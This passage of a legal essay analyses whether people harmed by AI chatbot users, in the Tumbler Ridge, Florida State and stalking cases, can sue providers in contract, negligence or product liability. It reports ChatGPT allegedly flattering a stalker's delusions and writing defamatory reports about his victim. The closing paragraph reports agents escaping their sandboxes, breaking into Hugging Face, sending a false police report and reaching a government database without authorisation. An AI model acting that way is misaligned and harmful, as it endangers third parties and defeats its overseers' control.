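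The economic objection is fairly strong when a user sues over her own use, because she gets a cheap service, knows something about how she uses it, and can stop. It is much weaker when she sues over someone else's use. The neighbour's attacker could have used ChatGPT whether or not the neighbour had an account, and closing her account would not have made her safer. A narrower rule than Fortnow and Kim's would apply a provider's terms only to harm from the claimant's own use. That would protect the neighbour and leave most of what users and providers agree unchanged.

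## Can a non-user enforce the provider's promises?

A non-user probably can't sue a provider for breaching its terms. The rules against violence, harassment and fake nudes are mainly promises by the user to the provider, and the provider reserves the power to enforce them but doesn't promise to. Even if a court found such a promise, a non-user would have to show that the contract was partly for her benefit, and she would probably have to accept its liability cap and arbitration clause.

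Several recent lawsuits concern users whom a provider had already identified as dangerous. Michigan Public (2026) describes one on behalf of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old who was seriously injured in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's automated system flagged the shooter's account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning", and that a safety team urged managers to notify the authorities. Managers allegedly deactivated the account instead, and did nothing when the shooter opened another. Sam Altman has apologised for not alerting the police. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a California woman's allegation that OpenAI had once deactivated her stalker's account after flagging him for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, but failed to suspend his access or warn anyone named in his chats.

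OpenAI's rules forbid violence and harassment, so both victims could complain that the company did not act on its own rules.

### Intended and incidental beneficiaries

American law on outsiders who sue on a contract goes back to *Lawrence v. Fox* (1859). Holly owed Lawrence $300 and lent Fox the same amount in return for Fox's promise to pay Lawrence. When Fox didn't pay, New York's highest court let Lawrence sue him, although Fox had made the promise to Holly.

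Nearly all American courts came to let some outsiders enforce a contract, but they struggled to define which ones. Section 302 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, adopted in 1979, separates intended beneficiaries from incidental ones. An outsider is an intended beneficiary only if giving her a right would carry out the parties' intention. In addition, either the promise must pay a debt owed to her, as in Lawrence's case, or the person who obtained the promise must have wanted her to have the benefit. Anyone else who gains from a contract is an incidental beneficiary and cannot sue. For example, if a man pays a gardener to cut down a hedge that blocks his neighbour's view, the neighbour can't sue the gardener for failing to turn up.

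California's version matters most for AI because OpenAI and Anthropic both choose California law. Sharmalee Goonewardene, who worked for a travel company, said that she had not received all the overtime pay she was due. She sued her employer and also ADP, the firm that ran its payroll, arguing that the payroll contract was for the employees' benefit. The California Supreme Court rejected her claim against ADP. An outsider has to establish three things, as Cantil-Sakauye wrote in *Goonewardene v. ADP, LLC* (2019):

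1. She is likely to benefit from the contract.
2. Benefiting her was a motivating purpose of the parties. It is not enough that they knew she might benefit.
3. Letting her sue is consistent with the contract's objectives and the parties' reasonable expectations.

For the third requirement, the court asks how lawsuits by outsiders would affect the aims of the contract, whether or not the parties ever thought about such lawsuits. Goonewardene did not meet the second and third requirements. Employers hire payroll firms for their own convenience, and if every employee could sue the firm, its fees would go up. Her employer could also sue ADP for bad work, and she could recover all her unpaid wages from her employer.

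### A usage policy under the California test

Before the test applies, the assaulted neighbour has to find a promise that the provider made. An agreement not to plan violence with ChatGPT is the user's promise, so the neighbour could at most enforce it against her attacker, whom she can already sue for assault.

The provider's own commitments are much weaker. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version that took effect on 20 November, come closest to a promise with the sentence "We monitor and enforce policies with privacy safeguards in place", but that could be only a description of what the company does. OpenAI's terms for individuals require users to follow the policies, but a clause makes those terms the entire agreement, so the company could argue that the sentence about monitoring never became part of the contract. The services agreement that OpenAI offered businesses in May 2025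 expressly incorporates the usage policies, but it also rules out third-party beneficiaries.

| Document | What it contains about outsiders | Value to a victim |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's terms for individuals | A right to suspend accounts whose use could harm "anyone else" | A power, with no duty to use it |
| OpenAI's usage policies | "Everyone has a right to safety and security", as the reason for a list of bans | Evidence of purpose |
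| OpenAI's business agreement, May 2025 | A denial that it gives any third party a right to sue, "contractual or otherwise" | Defeats a contract claim |
| Anthropic's consumer terms | A ban on conduct that exposes "any other third party" to harm; a right to report users to the police "at our sole discretion" | A promise by the user, and a power |

None of these documents names the public or victims as beneficiaries. Among outsiders, the two companies' consumer terms give rights only to businesses such as suppliers and distributors, which may rely on the limits of liability. A judge could reasonably infer that the companies' lawyers knew how to give outsiders rights and chose not to give any to victims.

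If a court nevertheless found that OpenAI had promised to enforce its ban on violence, the neighbour would probably meet the first requirement, since she is safer if OpenAI suspends a man who is planning to attack her. OpenAI could answer that he might open a second account, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter allegedly did.

On the second requirement, the line about everyone's right to safety is her best evidence, because it gives protecting people as the reason for the bans. That need only be a motivating purpose, not the main one. But the contract is between OpenAI and a user. Users typically sign up to get a chatbot, and her attacker didn't subscribe to protect her. OpenAI would also argue that it bans violent users partly to protect itself.

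The third requirement is the hardest to meet. In *Martinez v. Socoma Companies* (1974), companies had contracted with the federal government to train and employ unemployed people. The trainees who never got jobs sued. The California Supreme Court accepted that the government had meant to benefit them, but they still lost, largely because the contracts set their own dispute procedure and limited the companies' liability. OpenAI's terms include an arbitration procedure and a liability cap, which would also weigh against a non-user's claim. Oakland had a similar problem when it sued over the move of its football team, the Raiders. The law firm Severson & Werson reports that the city showed both that it benefited from the National Football League's relocation policy and that one purpose of the policy was to benefit host cities, but lost on the third requirement.

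Users might also object to the monitoring that such lawsuits would encourage. If every victim of a missed threat could sue under the terms, a provider would have a reason to read more conversations. In September 2026 two ChatGPT users sued OpenAI, alleging that "strangers" at other companies review millions of conversations without consent (Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*).

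The neighbour's best reply comes from *Lucas v. Hamm* (1961), in which California's Supreme Court decided that people who lose an inheritance because a lawyer drafted a will badly can sue the lawyer. The client is dead, so nobody else can enforce the contract, just as a man planning an assault will never sue OpenAI for failing to suspend him. This answers the point that Goonewardene's employer could sue ADP. But it doesn't show that OpenAI's contract with the man was meant to benefit the neighbour, whereas a client who has a will drawn up wants above all to benefit his heirs.

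### *Doe v. Wal-Mart*

The closest precedent is a lawsuit against Wal-Mart by workers at its suppliers' factories in China, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Swaziland and Nicaragua. Since 1992 Wal-Mart had required its foreign suppliers to follow a code on pay, hours, forced labour, child labour and discrimination. The workers alleged that Wal-Mart knew suppliers often broke the code. They said that only 8 per cent of its audits in 2004 were unannounced, that workers were coached on what to tell auditors, and that Wal-Mart's low prices and short deadlines forced suppliers to break the code.

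The workers' contract claim rested on a sentence stating that Wal-Mart "will undertake affirmative measures", such as inspections, to monitor the code. In *Doe v. Wal-Mart* (2009), the Ninth Circuit read this as giving Wal-Mart a right to inspect, not a duty to. The sentence was in a paragraph headed "Right of Inspection", which set out consequences for a supplier that broke the code but none for Wal-Mart if it didn't inspect. The suppliers had made their promises of decent conditions to Wal-Mart, so the workers could not use those promises to sue Wal-Mart itself.

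An AI victim is in a worse position than the workers. "Will undertake" is stronger language than the "reserve the right" in OpenAI's terms, and it still wasn't enough. The workers were also an identifiable group whose conditions were the whole subject of the code, while the neighbour is one of billions of people whom some user might attack.

The AI victim also has a stronger case because a chatbot may have helped plan the assault or, as Adams's estate alleges, reinforced the attacker's delusions, whereas Wal-Mart bought goods from the employers who mistreated the workers. This does little for a contract claim, but it gives the victim a negligence claim about what the product did, separate from any claim that the company failed to supervise someone else.

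### Suing on the terms means accepting the limits

Even if a non-user persuaded a court that she was an intended beneficiary, under section 309 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* her rights would come from the contract and be subject to its defects and limits. The textbook chapter *Third-Party Beneficiaries* says she gets no greater rights than the person who obtained the promise. An older treatise, Page's *The Law Of Contracts*, applies this to amounts, so the company can't owe her more than the contract requires.

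This would severely limit what the neighbour could recover. OpenAI's cap may not apply to a negligence claim, but it clearly applies to a claim for breach of the terms. If her attacker had paid $20 a month for a year, she, like him, could recover at most $240. She might get nothing, because the terms also exclude consequential damages, and a court could well treat her injuries as consequential damage from the failure to close his account. OpenAI could also argue that the attacker broke the contract first, by planning the assault, and that this released it from any promise to enforce the rules.

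A non-user who sued to enforce the provider's terms would probably have to arbitrate too, since a person who sues on a contract usually can't reject its arbitration clause. But courts disagree, and the law firm Winston & Strawn describes one line of Illinois cases holding that nobody can compel a third-party beneficiary to arbitrate, and another suggesting that a beneficiary who sues to enforce the contract may have to. A careful lawyer would leave out the contract claim and cite the usage policy only as evidence that the provider foresaw the danger.

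English law reaches a similar result. Under the 1999 statute, an outsider can generally enforce a term that benefits her only if the contract identifies her by name, class or description, and the company keeps its defences under the contract. *Chapter 5* of UNIDROIT's international principles likewise makes a beneficiary's right subject to the agreement's conditions and limitations. German courts go further for people close to a party. A tenant's family, for example, can claim under the lease if the landlord's carelessness injures them. A user's child might benefit from that doctrine, but a stranger whom the user attacks almost certainly would not.

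### Should contract law do more for outsiders?

Some law professors think that contract law pays too little attention to the people whom contracts harm. Aditi Bagchi argues in *Other People's Contracts* (2015) that courts should consider outsiders' interests when they interpret a contract. When wording is ambiguous, a judge who followed her could prefer the reading that avoids harm to outsiders. OpenAI's statement "We monitor and enforce" is ambiguous, so such a judge could read it as a commitment.

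Kishanthi Parella's *Protecting Third Parties in Contracts* (2021) responds to the failure of lawsuits over abuses in supply chains. She proposes that contracting parties should have to take outsiders into account when they have reason to know that performing the contract puts those outsiders at risk of physical harm. A provider that lists violence, weapons and sexual abuse among its forbidden uses would find it hard to deny that it knew of the risk. The proposal would help the neighbour more than the defamed councillor, whose injury is not physical.

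David Hoffman and Cathy Hwang wrote *The Social Cost of Contract* (2021) during the Covid-19 pandemic, when holding a wedding or a conference could spread the disease. They found older cases in which courts had excused or rewritten deals that had become dangerous to the public, so that a party who broke a contract to protect others did not bear the whole loss. Applied to AI, this reasoning would mainly help a provider sued by a user for closing his account. It supports the idea that a contract's risks to the public are a proper concern for courts, but it doesn't give a victim grounds to sue.

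The usual objection is that companies could not predict whom they would owe, or how much. In *H.R. Moch Co. v. Rensselaer Water Co.* (1928), a water company had contracted to supply a city's hydrants. A warehouse burned down, allegedly because the company failed to provide enough water. Judge Cardozo, who had let MacPherson sue Buick 12 years earlier, refused to let the warehouse's owner sue because he thought liability to everyone in the city would have no reasonable limit. ChatGPT could harm far more people than a city's water company could. Providers would also pass the added cost on to users through higher prices, the concern that counted against Goonewardene.

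A more practical difficulty is that companies write the contracts. If ambitious safety language created liability, a provider could soften it or add the sentence OpenAI already uses with businesses. Bagchi's approach works only on unclear wording, so a provider could avoid it with clearer terms. Parella's duty would be harder to avoid if courts made it mandatory, but it would then look much like negligence, which already protects people from foreseeable physical harm regardless of the contract. It seems better to develop the duty in negligence directly than to reach it through a subscription agreement the victim never agreed to.

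### Promises made to the public

Providers also make promises outside their contracts. In 2023, 15 AI companies gave the White House eight voluntary commitments, which included ensuring that products are safe before release (*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025)). OpenAI went into more detail after the first Tumbler Ridge lawsuits. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published on 28 April, the company says it bans people who plan violence, may ban their other accounts, and tries to stop them opening new ones. It also says it notifies the police when a user's conversations point to an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

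Nobody gave OpenAI anything in return for these statements, so they are hard to enforce as a contract. American courts sometimes enforce a promise that wasn't part of a bargain when somebody reasonably relied on it, but a person attacked by a stranger will rarely have read the company's safety page, let alone acted on it.

Negligent undertaking is a more promising theory. In tort law, someone who takes on a task he should recognise as necessary to protect others must do it with reasonable care, even if he had no duty to start. The claimant must also show that the defendant's carelessness increased the danger, that he took over a duty someone else owed her, or that she or the person he was helping relied on him. The Wal-Mart workers lost on this theory too, because Wal-Mart had only reserved a right to cancel orders. OpenAI has gone further by running a monitoring system, having trained staff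 review flagged accounts, and announcing when it calls the police.

A victim would still have trouble proving that she was worse off than if OpenAI had never monitored anyone. She might succeed if, for example, a relative of the attacker reported him to OpenAI and then didn't call the police because the company said it would handle the matter. The theory could also have the awkward effect of making a company that looks for dangerous users and handles them badly owe more than one that never looks. Whether a provider has a duty to warn regardless of what it has undertaken is a separate question of negligence law.

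States can act on broken public promises without being party to any contract, because consumer protection laws forbid companies from misleading the public about their products. Eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026), and Texas sued on 23 October (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). A state could bring a similar case over the April statement if it found that OpenAI routinely failed to report threats that met the company's own standard.

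Such a case could change the company's conduct, but civil penalties normally go to the state. A victim who sues for herself under California's Unfair Competition Law has to show that she lost money or property because of the unlawful practice. If she alleges deception, she generally also has to show that she relied on it. The neighbour might have medical bills, but she did not rely on anything OpenAI published about its monitoring, because she had no reason to read it.

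## What must a non-user prove to win against an AI provider?

A non-user is largely free of the provider's terms, but she must still prove that the provider breached a duty of care or that its product was defective, and that this caused a loss the law compensates. She may also have to defeat a free speech defence. Duty is usually the hardest element to prove when a user caused the harm, because American courts rarely hold one person liable for another's crime.

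As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether an AI provider owes a duty to a violent user's victims. This is partly because the San Francisco Superior Court paused its ChatGPT cases, including discovery motions.

### Three groups of lawsuits against OpenAI

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two relatives at home, six people at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had closed her first ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police. In April 2026 Edelson PC (2026), a law firm that represents several of the families, filed seven lawsuits in federal court in California, alleging negligence, wrongful death, aiding and abetting, product liability and unfair competition. By November there were 41 lawsuits, and the plaintiffs included the province and the school district (McIntyre, 2026,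 *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

OpenAI's safety staff allegedly wanted to alert the authorities, but the company says the threat did not meet its threshold for telling the police. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, reports that OpenAI's September motions argued that the cases should be heard in British Columbia. The individual plaintiffs answered that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California, and that under British Columbia's wrongful death rules some families might recover little more than funeral costs. On 18 November OpenAI filed another motion, arguing that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots.

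British Columbia's attorney general complained in September that OpenAI would not share the shooter's chats with the province (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). In early December a federal judge refused to keep the chats confidential and ordered their release with most redactions removed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). What ChatGPT wrote to the shooter could affect whether OpenAI owed anyone a duty, which the order does not settle.

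The April 2025 shooting at Florida State University killed two people. The widow of one alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. A survivor, Reese Gourley, has also sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton (2026), in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). OpenAI's defence in Florida is that it could not have known what the gunman planned. That defence would be much harder to make about the Tumbler Ridge shooting, because OpenAI employees had read the shooter's conversations months earlier.

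In the stalking case, the victim says she warned OpenAI herself. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) reprints much of her complaint, filed under the name Jane Doe. Her ex-boyfriend believed that he had found a cure for sleep apnoea and that powerful people were pursuing him. ChatGPT allegedly told him he was a "level 10 in sanity" and wrote clinical-looking reports that portrayed Doe as abusive and dangerous, which he sent to her family, colleagues and clients.

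In August 2025, OpenAI's safety system deactivated the user's account. A human reviewer restored it the next day, although it contained chats with titles such as "Violence list expansion". In November, Doe reported him to OpenAI, which called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and promised appropriate action, but allegedly did nothing. Police arrested him in January 2026 on charges that included bomb threats. After Doe sued in April, OpenAI told Bloomberg Government that it had suspended the relevant accounts.

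### When must a company protect people from its users?

A person generally has no duty to control someone else's behaviour or to warn the likely victim. Courts distinguish misfeasance, which is making another person's position worse by acting, from nonfeasance, which is failing to help. A driver who carelessly runs over a pedestrian commits misfeasance, while a passer-by who sees the car coming and doesn't shout commits nonfeasance at most, and usually has no duty to the pedestrian. The main exception is when the person has a special relationship with the attacker or the victim, such as a jailer's with a prisoner or a school's with its pupils.

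The California Supreme Court extended that exception in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a University of California hospital, had told his therapist that he meant to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The clinicians told the campus police, who found him rational and let him go, and nobody warned Tarasoff or her family before he killed her. The court held that once a therapist determines, or should have determined, that a patient is seriously dangerous to someone, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person. Tarasoff was not the therapist's patient, so she was in much the same position as a non-user. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) counts 29 states that now impose a duty to warn or protect on therapists, 17 that only allow them to warn, and four with neither rule.

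Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the Tumbler Ridge school, relies on *Tarasoff*, arguing that ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for some users, including the shooter. OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a "licensed psychotherapist" under California law. That is true, and it puts OpenAI outside the statute California passed in 1985, which mainly limits therapists' liability. But *Tarasoff* rested on the therapist's relationship with the patient, so the lack of a licence doesn't settle whether the court's original reasoning applies to OpenAI.

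OpenAI may have a better argument in the same court's ruling on the campus police. The officers had questioned Poddar and knew about the threat, but the court held that they had no duty to warn Tarasoff because they had no special relationship with her or with him. OpenAI can argue that its reviewers were in the same position because they looked at one worrying case and had no continuing responsibility for the person.

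The plaintiffs can reply that OpenAI's connection with the shooter lasted longer than a police interview. The company stored her conversations, employed people to review dangerous ones, and could close her account. But it couldn't confine her, and most people don't use ChatGPT for anything like therapy. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), athletes whose coach had sexually abused them sued the sport's national body and the US Olympic Committee. The California courts held that the committee, despite its power over the national body, had no special relationship with the coach or the athletes and so no duty to protect them. The claim against the national body, which dealt with the coach directly, survived. OpenAI dealt directly with its users, so it seems more like the national body than the committee.

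Some courts also require an identifiable victim. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood, and he killed one within a day. The California Supreme Court found no duty to warn because he had not threatened any particular child. Doe is in a much stronger position on this point than the Tumbler Ridge families. She told OpenAI that she was the target, and her stalker allegedly named her in the chats. The families' complaints refer to a threat against real people, and the chats may show whether the shooter named any of them.

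A court may refuse to recognise a duty for policy reasons even when there is a special relationship. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), a construction worker allegedly caught Covid-19 through his employer's carelessness and gave it to his wife, who became severely ill. The California Supreme Court agreed that her illness was foreseeable but refused to make employers liable to workers' households, because of the number of possible claims and the burden on businesses.

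Lior supports a narrow duty for AI companies. She points out that therapists have to break a strict promise of confidentiality to warn anyone, while chatbot companies have weaker confidentiality obligations. A negligence rule would also avoid the dispute over whether a chatbot is a product. But she notes that even trained psychotherapists predict violence badly, and that a broad duty could push companies to spy on users and report many harmless ones.

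A hypothetical example illustrates her concern about harmless users. Suppose a provider has a billion users, 1,000 of whom are planning a killing, and its filter catches 900 of those and wrongly flags one other user in 10,000. It would flag about 100,000 innocent people, more than 100 for each attacker it caught. This is a good reason not to require providers to call the police after every automatic flag. It is a weaker argument against a duty that begins only when human reviewers conclude that a threat is credible. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs say reviewers reached that conclusion in their case. Lior also expects that courts would not let a company avoid such a duty by ceasing to look for threats.

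English law also imposes no general duty to prevent other people's wrongs, but it makes an exception when the defendant has control over the wrongdoer. In *Home Office v. Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders escaped from an island camp while their supervisors slept, and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could owe the yacht's owners a duty, because it was in charge of the boys and the danger to nearby boats was obvious.

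### Are a chatbot's replies the provider's own acts?

Plaintiffs don't need a special relationship if OpenAI increased the danger, because everyone has a general duty not to carelessly put others at risk. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving round the city. Two teenagers racing to find him forced another car off the road and killed its driver, who had nothing to do with the contest. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station even though the teenagers had driven recklessly, because its broadcasts had encouraged them.

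The plaintiffs in all three groups of lawsuits want courts to treat their cases like Weirum's. Their best argument is that OpenAI itself produced the replies. It trained the model, chose how agreeable to make it, and ran it on computers it owned or rented. Doe says the company removed safeguards that used to make ChatGPT reject false premises. A company also can't easily blame its software as if it were a separate party. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own mistakes, although Moffatt was the airline's customer.

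OpenAI can argue that the replies depend on what the user asks for, that no employee chose the words, and that a determined attacker could get much of the same information from a library or a search engine. Courts have often accepted this kind of argument from internet companies. *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019) concerned a man who died after a website's automatic notifications helped him find a heroin dealer. The Ninth Circuit found that the site had not created the risk, because its features treated discussions of drugs like any other topic. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Istanbul nightclub accused social networks of aiding the Islamic State by hosting and recommending its posts. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim and called the companies' role largely passive.

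Those companies passed on what other people had written, but ChatGPT composes new text for one reader. It seems right to treat a reply as the provider's act when it adds something to the user's plan, such as advice on a particular target or confirmation of a delusion about a particular person. If a user merely mentions a plan and the chatbot changes the subject, the complaint is that the company failed to step in, and the plaintiffs would again need to show a special relationship. The Florida plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT helped with planning, so their theory may be stronger than their evidence of what OpenAI knew would suggest.

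Doe also argues negligent entrustment. Someone who lends a car to a driver he knows to be drunk is liable to the people the driver hits, and Doe says OpenAI did something similar when it restored her stalker's account. Restoring an account is an act, so this argument avoids part of the debate about nonfeasance. A court would have to accept that access to a chatbot is enough like access to a car or a gun, and that the danger was apparent to the reviewer.

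### Carelessness and defective products

If there is a duty, the plaintiffs must show that OpenAI fell below the standard of a reasonable company. The Tumbler Ridge complaints allege that employees recommended calling the police and managers overruled them, which a jury may find significant. OpenAI can use the same facts to argue that it reviewed the account carefully and that reasonable people disagreed. The court would also examine whether OpenAI's threshold for calling the police was reasonable. According to Lior, it required evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm, which a person planning an attack months ahead might never have met.

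Strict product liability would spare the plaintiffs this argument, but it applies only to products. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a Florida mother sued the company and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself following months of conversations on Character.AI. Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims and treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. The case settled before any trial or appeal, so the ruling remains one federal judge's preliminary view, though it is the obvious one for other plaintiffs to cite.

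The distinction between design and ideas goes back to cases about books. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopaedia and eating poisonous mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit held that the information in a book is not a product. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which courts had treated as products because pilots use them like a compass. A claim that ChatGPT gave an attacker bad advice looks like the mushroom case, while a claim that it agrees with whatever a delusional person believes, or that a banned user can open another account, is more like a complaint about a machine's design.

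Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a claimant in California can prove a design defect in two ways. She can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, as Doe argues. Or she can show that the design caused her injury, and then the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. That shift in the burden of proof would help a non-user considerably, because she doesn't have the company's test results.

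Claims about missing warnings are less useful to non-users. In a lawsuit over the suicide of Zane Shamblin, a ChatGPT user, his parents allege that proper warnings would have made him sceptical and led him to seek help, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). A warning might well do that for a lonely user, but a notice about psychological dependence seems less likely to have stopped somebody who was planning to shoot people.

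### Would the harm have happened anyway?

A claimant has to show that she would probably have escaped injury if the provider had done what it should have, or at least that its conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. In the Tumbler Ridge case, that depends on what the police would have done in June 2025 with a report about an 18-year-old's conversations, and whether their response would have prevented a shooting eight months later. When OpenAI argued for a trial in British Columbia, it said the case raised questions about local policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools. It could use the same list to argue that others had better chances to stop the shooter. The families would need evidence about police practice, such as how often officers visit people or remove guns after similar reports.

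Causation is hard to prove in a different way when the complaint is about advice. The Florida plaintiffs will have to show that the gunman would have acted differently, or done less damage, without ChatGPT. That will be hard if it told him things he could have found in a minute. Causation may be easier to prove in claims about delusions, because months of conversation may have created the motive, as Adams's estate argues about her son.

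OpenAI can also argue that the attacker's deliberate crime broke the chain of causation. Courts often accept this defence, but they reject it when the defendant was careless precisely because it failed to guard against that kind of crime. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken lock can't escape liability by arguing that the burglar chose to come in. If a court held that OpenAI had a duty to guard against a violent user, it would be odd for the court to excuse the company because of that user's violence.

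### Which losses the law compensates

Tort law compensates death and bodily injury more readily than other losses, so the Tumbler Ridge and Florida plaintiffs have little trouble showing a compensable loss, at least if American law applies. The law professor Eugene Volokh doubts most of Doe's case because her injuries appear to be pure emotional distress. Product liability generally requires physical injury to a person or property, and negligence allows claims for distress alone only in a narrow range of situations.

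Volokh thinks Doe might do better with a defamation claim, which she had not pleaded as of April. A false statement to a single person can be defamatory, and whoever first makes it can be liable when others foreseeably repeat it. ChatGPT allegedly wrote the reports, and Doe's stalker sent them to people who knew her. Walters lost partly because the only person who read the false statement didn't believe it, so Doe could look for readers who believed the reports.

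Negligence claims for purely financial losses usually fail. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), a leak at a gas storage site near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes, and local businesses lost their customers. The California Supreme Court refused to let the businesses recover lost income because they had suffered no personal injury or property damage, and because there was no sensible way to limit liability once losses spread from shops to their suppliers and then to the suppliers' employees. A faulty AI model used by thousands of companies could cause losses that spread in the same way. There are exceptions for certain close relationships and for torts such as defamation and fraud.

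| Person harmed | Main loss | Most natural claim against the provider | Likely sticking point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour whom a user assaults | Bodily injury | Negligence, product liability | Duty |
| Councillor whom a chatbot calls a fraudster | Reputation | Defamation | Fault, and a reader who believed it |
| Colleague in a fake nude | Distress, reputation | Privacy torts, product liability | The user's own role, and the kind of loss |
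| Family that loses a flat over a screening score | Money, a home | Discrimination law, if it applies | Negligence rarely covers money alone |
| Pedestrian hit by a delivery robot | Bodily injury | Product liability | Proving the defect |
| Company whose servers an AI agent damages | Data, repair costs | Negligence, interference with property | Whether lost data counts as damaged property |

### Free speech and Section 230

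Volokh also thinks the First Amendment may block claims like Doe's, and cites a long line of cases about people who copied what they had watched, read or heard. In *Olivia N. v. NBC* (1981), minors sexually attacked a child after a similar scene on television, and a California appeal court held that the network was not liable. A federal appeal court rejected claims against video game companies after a 14-year-old murdered schoolmates. The concern is that companies facing damages for careless speech would remove anything that might inspire a crime. Volokh and two co-authors argue that the same protection should cover AI output, chiefly because users have an interest in receiving it.

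OpenAI has compared chatbot conversations to books and video games in the Tumbler Ridge cases. The widow suing over the Florida shooting argues that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). She has some precedent, since the radio station in *Weirum* raised a free speech defense and lost. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the court let murder victims' relatives sue a publisher for aiding and abetting after a contract killer followed its manual on murder for hire. But the publisher had conceded for the purposes of the case that it meant to help criminals, which no AI company is likely to do. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway said she was not prepared at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

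Which of the two main defences plaintiffs face depends on what they complain about. If they complain about what ChatGPT wrote, they can call it the company's own act, but OpenAI can raise a First Amendment defence. If they complain that OpenAI never called the police, free speech is a poor defence, since the claim doesn't punish the company for anything ChatGPT wrote, but they need to show a special relationship. Many of the complaints make both arguments, which seems sensible.

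Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, is probably less of an obstacle for non-users suing AI providers than for people suing social networks. It protects an online service from being treated as the publisher of information that somebody else provided, but not if the service is responsible, even in part, for creating that information. A provider would clearly struggle to argue that its chatbot's own sentences came from somebody else, and Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Judge Conway to dismiss Garcia's case. The defence is stronger where the chatbot repeats a user's words or where a platform hosts what the user later posts.

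The stalking case resembles *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), in which a woman's ex-boyfriend posted fake profiles of her and a Yahoo manager promised to have them removed. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred her claim that Yahoo carelessly failed to remove them, but not a claim that she had relied on the promise. Doe also says that a company promised to act. If she held off on other steps because of that promise, she could plead reliance.

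### When the provider's own machine does the harm

The bystanders in *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025) had a much easier case to prove. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran past a stop sign and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Neither victim had an agreement with Tesla.

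In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami set compensatory damages at $129 million and assigned 33 per cent of the fault to Tesla and the rest to McGee. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing the company's total liability to about $243 million. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, leaving an appeal to the Eleventh Circuit as Tesla's main way to contest it.

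McGee admitted that he had not been watching the road, and the plaintiffs still won. A car is plainly a product, the injuries were physical, and drivers who trust a driver-assistance system too much are a foreseeable danger of selling it. Tesla also had no free-speech defense. McGee was careless, whereas the users in the shooting cases killed on purpose, and juries and judges are more willing to blame a manufacturer for failing to plan for carelessness than for failing to prevent intentional killing. The verdict is encouraging for a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot, but it gives the Tumbler Ridge families little guidance on duty.

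When an AI agent causes harm, there may be no user involved. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their supposedly protected environments, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which the group filed with three other organisations against five AI companies, alleges that OpenAI did not notice for days. It also lists other incidents, including a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police and unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database.

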